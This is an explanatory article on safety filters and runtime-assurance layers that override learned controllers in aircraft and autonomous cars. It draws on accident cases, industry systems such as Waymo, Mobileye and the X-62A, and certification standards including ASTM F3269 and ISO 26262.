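| Filter | Completed, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Completed, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
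| None | 15 | 23.6 s | 0 | – |
| γ fixed at 0.08 | 60 | 31.4 s | 60 | 31.3 s |
| γ fixed at 0.55 | 60 | 30.4 s | 48 | 31.9 s |
| γ set by confidence | 60 | 30.2 s | 60 | 30.8 s |

The new filter was as safe as the cautious one and slightly faster than either of the other two. It beat the cautious filter by only 1.2 seconds a lap with normal grip and 0.5 with low grip. The autoencoder could not detect the loss of grip, so the method depended on a coincidence. Confidence fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and grip happened to matter most there. On a familiar straight road covered in ice, confidence would stay high and the filter would remain permissive. Borquez and Fisac state as a condition of their hypothesis that confidence must be low where the filter's model fails.

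### Overrides that acted on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight computers twice pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft had three units that supplied its angle of attack, and one of them was sending brief false values. The computers normally used the average of two units and checked both against the third. If one of the two deviated sharply, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This rule handled almost every fault, but it failed when a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers then averaged a false reading of 50.6° with a correct one of 2.3° and responded to an angle of 26°. Two protective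 functions lowered the nose, as they were designed to do at such an angle. According to the ATSB, the pilots' control sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

The ATSB knew of no other case of this fault in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, a rate within what the certification rules allowed for an event this severe. But the designers' reviews, tests and simulations had all missed it. Airbus then redesigned the rule for processing the readings.

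The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a sensor gave a falsely high angle-of-attack reading soon after take-off. Software called MCAS responded by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so it could not compare their readings. It could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, and on the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5° or more. It acts only once per event, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

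These systems overrode human pilots, and the 737 MAX accidents partly involved pilots' training, workload and confusing alarms, which have no counterpart in a neural network. But a filter around a network can fail in the same way, because a false state estimate can lead it to replace a safe command with a dangerous one, whatever the command's source. The risk may be greater with a network, which can't recognise a malfunction and fight it as the pilots did, so the filter's own sensor checks must provide that protection. If the network and the filter use the same faulty sensor, they may also produce the same error.

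Restricting when a filter can intervene can reduce the harm from false sensor readings. On the A330, the protection against high angles of attack waits two seconds before acting when the aircraft is below 500 feet. The flight computers reject a sensor unit whose false reading lasts more than one second, so a false spike from one unit can't trigger the protection near the ground.

### False and missed interventions

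Waiting to confirm a hazard before braking can also be fatal. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then suppressed braking for one second.

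Uber had introduced this pause because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the safety driver to step in. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The driver was looking at a phone, and investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

When the pause began, the car was travelling at about 19 m/s, roughly 22 m from the point of impact. Braking at 6 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 10 m/s instead of the actual 17 m/s. To prevent the collision by braking alone, the software would have had to predict her path sooner.

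False alarms are a reasonable concern because real emergencies are rare. If the perception software processes ten images a second and reports a nonexistent obstacle in one image out of 10,000, the car brakes unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, there are 3,600 false interventions for each necessary one, and any false intervention could cause a rear-end collision.

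If the filter waits for two such images in a row and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to one in about 2,800 hours, and the wait adds only 2 m of travel at 20 m/s. But a reflection or a shadow usually lasts for many images, so the errors are not independent and the real improvement is much smaller. Longer waits soon exceed the car's margin. In a full second the car travels 20 m, three times its margin in the running example.

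Given the probability p that the danger is real, a designer can compare the expected harm of each mistake. Braking is the better choice if

p × (harm of a missed intervention) > (1 − p) × (harm of a false one).

If failing to brake for a real danger is 99 times as harmful as braking unnecessarily, the filter should brake whenever the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1%. A filter with a robust guarantee must brake for any danger its assumptions allow, however improbable. This is practical only if the sensors rarely give false alarms.

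The filter can also brake gently while it waits for confirmation. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 53.3 m to stop if it waits a second before braking fully, but 46 m if it brakes at 2 m/s² during that second. If the alarm is false, the passengers feel a second of mild braking, and a driver close behind has time to react.

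## Filters in service and how regulators treat them

Most of the filters in earlier sections have published equations, so outsiders can check the proofs. Companies and air forces publish much less about the filters they have put on real vehicles. Readers can still ask whether the layer that overrides the learned controller is deterministic, whether it is independent of that controller, and how much of the evidence for it is public.

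### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that carried the Guardrails filter in 2024, also has an older filter. According to The Air Current, its *safety trips* date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force gave the aircraft new computers for machine learning in 2022 but left the safety trips unchanged.

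Comparing measurements with preset limits is deterministic, and these limits can't depend on a network that arrived two decades later. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, says that after a trip the situation seems to keep getting worse at first, then slowly improves. Because of the trips, the school could rate all of these test flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

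In April 2024, the Air Force announced that learned controllers had flown the aircraft, including in dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Such rapid changes are practical because the safety trips work with any controller.

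The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places the 21 flights before the dogfights and reports no takeovers during those flights either. With no takeovers in 21 flights, the true rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight. Neither article gives the number of safety trips, which disconnect the AI without pilot action, so the flights provide little evidence of how often the AI needed the filter.

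The tests continued in 2026. In February, Lockheed Martin announced that its AI had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres at more than 100 test points, with a safety crew ready to intervene, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 intercepts of a real jet over eight flights, in which the AI used data from a live infrared sensor. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that in April a parallel programme tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user, but it gives no results.

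New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that a safety pilot is aboard on every test flight. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that AI was also flying an F-16 converted from the regular fleet, again under human supervision. The record is therefore evidence for a filter whose recovery ends with a human pilot taking over. An uncrewed aircraft would need a fallback that keeps it safe without a pilot.

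### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so their filter can't hand control to a person in the car. Learned models plan the path, and a second layer checks it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) called this layer "separate and rigorous", and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) described it as "AI-based". The layer uses techniques that include reinforcement learning to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and it acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

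This differs from a plain deterministic filter, such as one that brakes when p − v²/12 reaches zero. The limits may be explicit formulas, but if a learned model checks whether a path meets them, a proof would also have to cover that check. The learned monitor of Oh and colleagues had the same weakness and let some violations through.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and its automated evaluator from one large model. According to the December post, the same part of this model generates paths for the car and "signals for trajectory validation". If the onboard layer relies on those signals, a single error, such as a missed row of cones, could both produce a dangerous path and let it pass the check. The posts don't specify which sensors the layer uses, how often it intervenes or what the car does when it rejects a path.

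Waymo publishes crash statistics, and Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites its claims of 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. These figures reflect the whole system, including its sensors, maps, learned driver and choice of roads. An excellent learned driver that rarely needed its filter could produce the same figures as a mediocre one with an excellent filter. To assess the filter, outsiders would need a record of its interventions, like the list of 101 rejections that Pek and Althoff examined by hand, and an estimate of what would have happened without each one.

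### Mobileye and Nvidia

Mobileye has published more of its decision rule. Its planner must stay within the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which are deterministic and which anyone can check. Mobileye builds one picture of the surroundings from cameras and another from radar and lidar (a laser scanner) to make their perception errors independent.

A 2024 Mobileye paper adds Primary-Guardian-Fallback, a way to combine three components that may each be wrong. The primary proposes an answer, such as a path. The guardian checks whether it is acceptable, and if not, the car uses the fallback's answer. The result is right whenever at most one of the three is wrong. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good path, for example, the car follows the fallback's path, which is also good. If each component errs independently in one case out of 1,000, the combination errs in about three cases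 out of a million. The components can be neural networks, so this figure depends entirely on their errors being independent.

In 2019 Nvidia published its own rule, the Safety Force Field. It assigns each road user a safety procedure, such as braking in lane, and computes the space that user would sweep through while carrying it out. The car may not act in a way that makes these spaces overlap. The rule is similar to a barrier built from a fallback, and it is explicit, like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

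In January 2026, Nvidia described a different arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A learned model drives the car while conventional driving software runs alongside it. An evaluator switches to the conventional software when confidence in the learned model is too low. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the conventional software as simpler and safer. It is still far more complicated than a rule to brake in a straight line, so verifying it is a large task. That confidence can also be misplaced, as in the example of the familiar but icy road in the section on sensors.

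### The case for end-to-end learning

An end-to-end system uses a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems. In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo, the company with the longest record.

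Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued the opposite in October 2025. He said human driving involves judgements that are hard to write down. For example, whether a driver goes through a large puddle or briefly uses the oncoming lane depends on how deep the water seems and how far the road is clear. He also argued that splitting the software into perception and planning loses information. A car should wait for birds that are about to cross the road but go round birds that have settled on it. A list of objects and positions does not capture this difference, but a network trained to steer directly from images can learn it.

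The same argument counts against a badly designed filter, because a rule that forbids the oncoming lane would also forbid the sensible way round the puddle. But the argument mainly concerns building a good task policy and doesn't cover how to catch that policy's rare mistakes. A filter can sit behind an end-to-end network as easily as behind any other. Elluswamy adds that the network can also output a three-dimensional map of its surroundings or a verbal explanation of its decisions. Engineers can use these outputs to find faults, but they aren't an independent check because they come from the network being checked.

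### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is by far the most common safety filter on the road. A human driver takes the place of the learned controller, and the filter brakes when it predicts a crash and the driver hasn't reacted. Manufacturers rarely publish the exact rule, and many use neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians, so the override may be no more analytic than Waymo's. There is much better evidence that automatic emergency braking works, because researchers can compare millions of cars with and without it.

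In January 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported that the system had cut crashes into the rear of another vehicle by 49%. The reduction was 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, it was 9%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had earlier found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but no benefit on unlit roads at night.

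These figures measure the filter more directly than Waymo's do, but only when it is backing up human drivers. Like Auto GCAS, the system intervenes late to avoid annoying people who were about to brake anyway. A filter that lets half of these crashes happen is a valuable backup for a human driver, but it is far from a robust guarantee. NHTSA's 2024 rule on emergency braking also tests for false alarms. The car has to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking noticeably.

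### A hazard without a collision

All of these layers work mainly to prevent collisions. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after incidents in which, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. On 5 November, three of its cars had driven into a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

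The California DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering areas with workers and equipment, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Similar incidents in the spring had led Waymo to pause freeway rides in May and recall nearly 3,900 cars in June. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the department will lift the freeway ban.

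Suppose the car in the running example is travelling at 20 m/s towards a closed lane that begins 40 m ahead. The cones marking the closure are far enough apart to drive between, and the nearest solid object is a parked digger 300 m away. If the failure set contains only collisions, the filter computes a margin of 300 − 33.3, or about 267 m, and passes every command. The car drives into the work zone without violating the filter's guarantee.

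The designer can fix this without changing the method by having the filter treat the start of the closure as a wall, so that it brakes exactly as it does for the stationary obstacle. But the sensors then have to recognise a closure from cones, signs and flashing lights, which vary much more than the rear end of a lorry. Stopping in a live freeway lane is also dangerous, so the filter needs a fallback that changes lanes.

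Other rules are harder to express as forbidden places. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if already inside. An ordinary failure set can represent the ban on entering but not the duty to leave. A shield could enforce that duty if it came with a deadline, such as 60 seconds.

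The incidents don't show which part of Waymo's system failed. The recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), says that the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing concerns the earlier incidents, and the quoted passage doesn't mention the validation layer. The incidents do show that someone has to draw up the list of failures, and that it must include more than collisions. CBS News also mentions a recall over cars that passed stopped school buses and a pause in service after cars entered flooded streets.

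The risk was foreseeable. When Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, one of its engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can differ on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

### The argument for verifying only the filter

A regulator who can't inspect a network line by line may still be able to approve the vehicle if a filter has been shown to contain the network's mistakes. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, sets out this argument for aircraft. Certification has to rule out unintended behaviour, which nobody can do for a large network, so the argument moves the burden to the filter:

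1. The network can cause an accident only if it sends an unsafe command and the filter lets that command through.
2. Engineers verify, to the highest standard, that the filter stops every unsafe command under stated conditions.
3. Under those conditions, no surprise in the network can cause the accident, so the network itself needs less evidence.

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace tested a safety filter on an aircraft steering itself along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using camera images. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance from satellite navigation, image processing and motion sensors, and the software used whichever had the highest confidence. If the aircraft drifted too far, the filter commanded it to slow down or stop. Slowing came first because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which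 avoids needless stops on a runway.

To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The filter intervened and kept the aircraft within its limits. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network, which is the main practical doubt about the argument.

### A standard for aircraft filters

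The standards body ASTM turned this argument into requirements in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The standard calls the unverified controller a *complex function*. This can be a neural network, a commercial product with no development records or, in one of the standard's examples, a human pilot. ASTM wrote F3269 mainly for uncrewed aircraft. According to the Japanese Standards Association, the 2026 volume of ASTM standards still lists the 2021 edition.

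The filter has four parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that looks for misbehaviour, a switch that selects the source of the command, and one or more recovery functions that act as fallbacks. Engineers must develop all four to the level of rigour that a safety assessment requires. The designer sets an outer boundary that the aircraft must never cross and an inner boundary that triggers the recovery. For the braking car, the outer boundary is contact with the obstacle, and the inner boundary is the point 34 m away where the filter takes over.

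The designer also has to work out where the filter can be trusted. ASTM defines this *coverage* as

D = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

Each D_R is the set of conditions in which engineers have verified one recovery function, and each D_M is the corresponding set for one monitor. A condition is within the system's coverage only if at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work there. Suppose engineers have verified a car's braking on dry roads and its camera-based monitor in daylight. The car's coverage is then dry roads in daylight. A radar-based monitor that also works in the dark would extend the coverage to dry roads at night, but no monitor could extend it to wet roads. The system may operate only within its coverage, so this set must be part of the operational design domain.

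Several other requirements address problems from earlier sections. The designer must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and make sure a recovery function is ready when the monitor calls for it. ASTM also recommends an acceptable rate of false alarms and advises against frequent switching. Like Hobbs and colleagues, it warns designers not to use a filter to make up for a bad controller.

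Under the ASTM standard, a manufacturer can update the complex function after certification with less new paperwork, which matters most for networks that engineers often retrain. But the standard only proposes a route to approval, and a regulator has to accept it for each aircraft. When ASTM wrote the standard, no formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

### What aviation regulators accept

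The joint American and European standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would instead require evidence about the network itself. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, about six months later than planned.

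The first issue of the standard will cover only networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen. Reinforcement learning, which produced many of the controllers in earlier sections, is deferred to a second issue. The standard also excludes A and B, the two highest of the five assurance levels.

A filter could bring more networks within that limit. Under ARP4754, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, if a catastrophic accident requires two independent parts to fail and one meets level A, the other can go down to level C. A filter at level A could therefore allow a network at level C to do a job that would otherwise require level A. The filter and network must be truly independent, and the guideline doesn't let the network fall below level C in such a case, however good the filter is. ASTM's practice sets no such minimum for a complex function.

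In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, which sets general rules for AI that assists people or works alongside them. By September 2026, comments had closed but EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the rules to individual areas such as aircraft certification.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance, which is not yet binding, to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human supervision. In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference in September, EASA (2026) states that the effort spent on assurance should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It accepts that a software tool used by an aviation company may need no approval of its own if something else fully and independently verifies the tool's output. The argument for filters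 uses the same reasoning, but EASA applies it there to tools on the ground, not to flight controls.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, but the agency has not yet issued a general method for certifying either kind. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported in July 2026 that both the FAA and EASA were still developing guidance. An FAA engineer co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the thinking behind the ASTM standard, with authors from Boeing and the German Aerospace Center. This shows interest within the agency but is not an official endorsement.

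### Rules for cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets designers formally credit a filter through *decomposition*, which splits one safety requirement between two parts. The standard ranks requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and those below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). A level D requirement can become two at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM.

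The last split suits a safety filter because the filter meets level D and the network then needs only ordinary quality management for that requirement. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the designer has to show that no single fault can defeat both. If the filter and the network share a camera, a power supply or a processor, the designer can't use this split until the analysis has dealt with each shared part.

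ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A camera that works perfectly but can't make out a white lorry against a bright sky has no fault. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations, so a filter that earns full credit under ISO 26262 may still fail under ISO 21448. The current, second edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and ISO is preparing a third. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles.

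UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), requires the developer to write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor to check it. The standard doesn't prescribe a filter or any other design. A filter's proof can support one branch of the argument. Other branches have to show that the failure set is complete, that the sensors are good enough and that the assumptions hold on real roads. The developer must also keep measuring whether the assumptions hold while the vehicle is in use. For a filter, that could mean tracking how often the brakes deliver less than 6 m/s².

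The United Nations writes vehicle rules that many countries, though not the United States, use for type approval. Its 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping contains a requirement that a filter could enforce directly. If a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. Multiplying by v gives a distance, v²/12 + 0.35v, which is the braking distance from the running example plus 0.35 seconds of travel. At a difference of 10 m/s, the car must cope with a gap of 11.8 m or more. The rule assumes that the other car holds its speed and that its sideways movement was visible beforehand, so a legal requirement can rest on the same kind of behavioural assumption as a proof.

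In January 2026, a UN working group approved the text of a much broader regulation on automated driving. Like UL 4600, it relies on a safety case. It also relies on physical tests, monitoring in service and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. A filter would count as evidence but would not be enough for approval.

### Shared causes of failure

The argument for verifying only the filter is weakest where the filter and the network can fail together. Suppose the network misses an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the obstacles it has to catch. If the errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10 million hours. If one in ten of the network's errors has a cause that also makes the monitor miss the obstacle, such as low sun or a dirty lens, both miss it about once in 100,000 hours. Joint misses are then about 100 times as frequent,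 even though neither part's average error rate has risen.

Separate software does not remove such causes. In the Collins design, the image-processing monitor can reset the position used by the satellite-navigation monitor, and the motion-sensor monitor starts from the better of those two monitors' estimates. A camera mounted at a slight angle could therefore cause errors in the network and, through these corrections, in all three monitors.

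ASTM requires the input manager to test all data for consistency before it reaches the filter, for example by comparing a change in position with the measured speed. This catches a sensor whose readings jump or freeze, but it misses an obstacle that no sensor reports, because the data are still consistent. A monitor with its own type of sensor, as in Mobileye's design, gives better protection, although heavy snow can degrade both cameras and lidar.

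### Frequent demands on the filter

As in the Auto GCAS example, a filter's failure rate matters more when the filter has to act often. Suppose a filter fails to stop one dangerous command in a million. To meet aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the network can send a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours. If it sends one every minute, the filter must miss no more than about one in 60 billion, a rate no test programme could confirm. Engineers would have to rely almost entirely on a proof and its assumptions.

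Hardware faults add to the problem. Suppose a filter fails without warning once in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 10 hours. On average, a failed filter stays undetected for 5 hours. If the filter has to correct the network once in 1,000 hours, the chance that a correction is needed during those 5 hours is about 0.5%, so an accident occurs once in 200 million hours. If it has to correct the network every minute, almost every failure leads to an accident within a minute or so, and the rate rises to one in a million hours. The filter is then part of the ordinary controls, and the network no longer provides any protection of its own.

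A regulator therefore has grounds to ask for evidence about the network even when the filter is excellent. ASTM's warning about poor design and the level C minimum in ARP4754 also support asking for it.

### Fallbacks that nobody has verified

Even a monitor that detects every danger can't protect the vehicle if the manoeuvre it triggers doesn't work. ASTM requires engineers to verify recovery functions as thoroughly as the rest of the filter, which rules out a learned fallback that they have only tested. A designer can still use such a fallback behind a verified monitor that simulates it, as described earlier, but then any simple manoeuvre kept in reserve has to meet the standard.

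ASTM also allows a human to act as the recovery function, as on the X-62A. A test pilot watching for trouble is a much stronger fallback than the driver of an ordinary car who has been reading for twenty minutes, and an empty robotaxi has nobody to take over. The usual fallback for such cars is to pull over or stop. On a freeway, this requires a gap in the next lane, a clear shoulder and drivers behind who react in time. The filter's coverage should include these conditions as well as the strength of the brakes.
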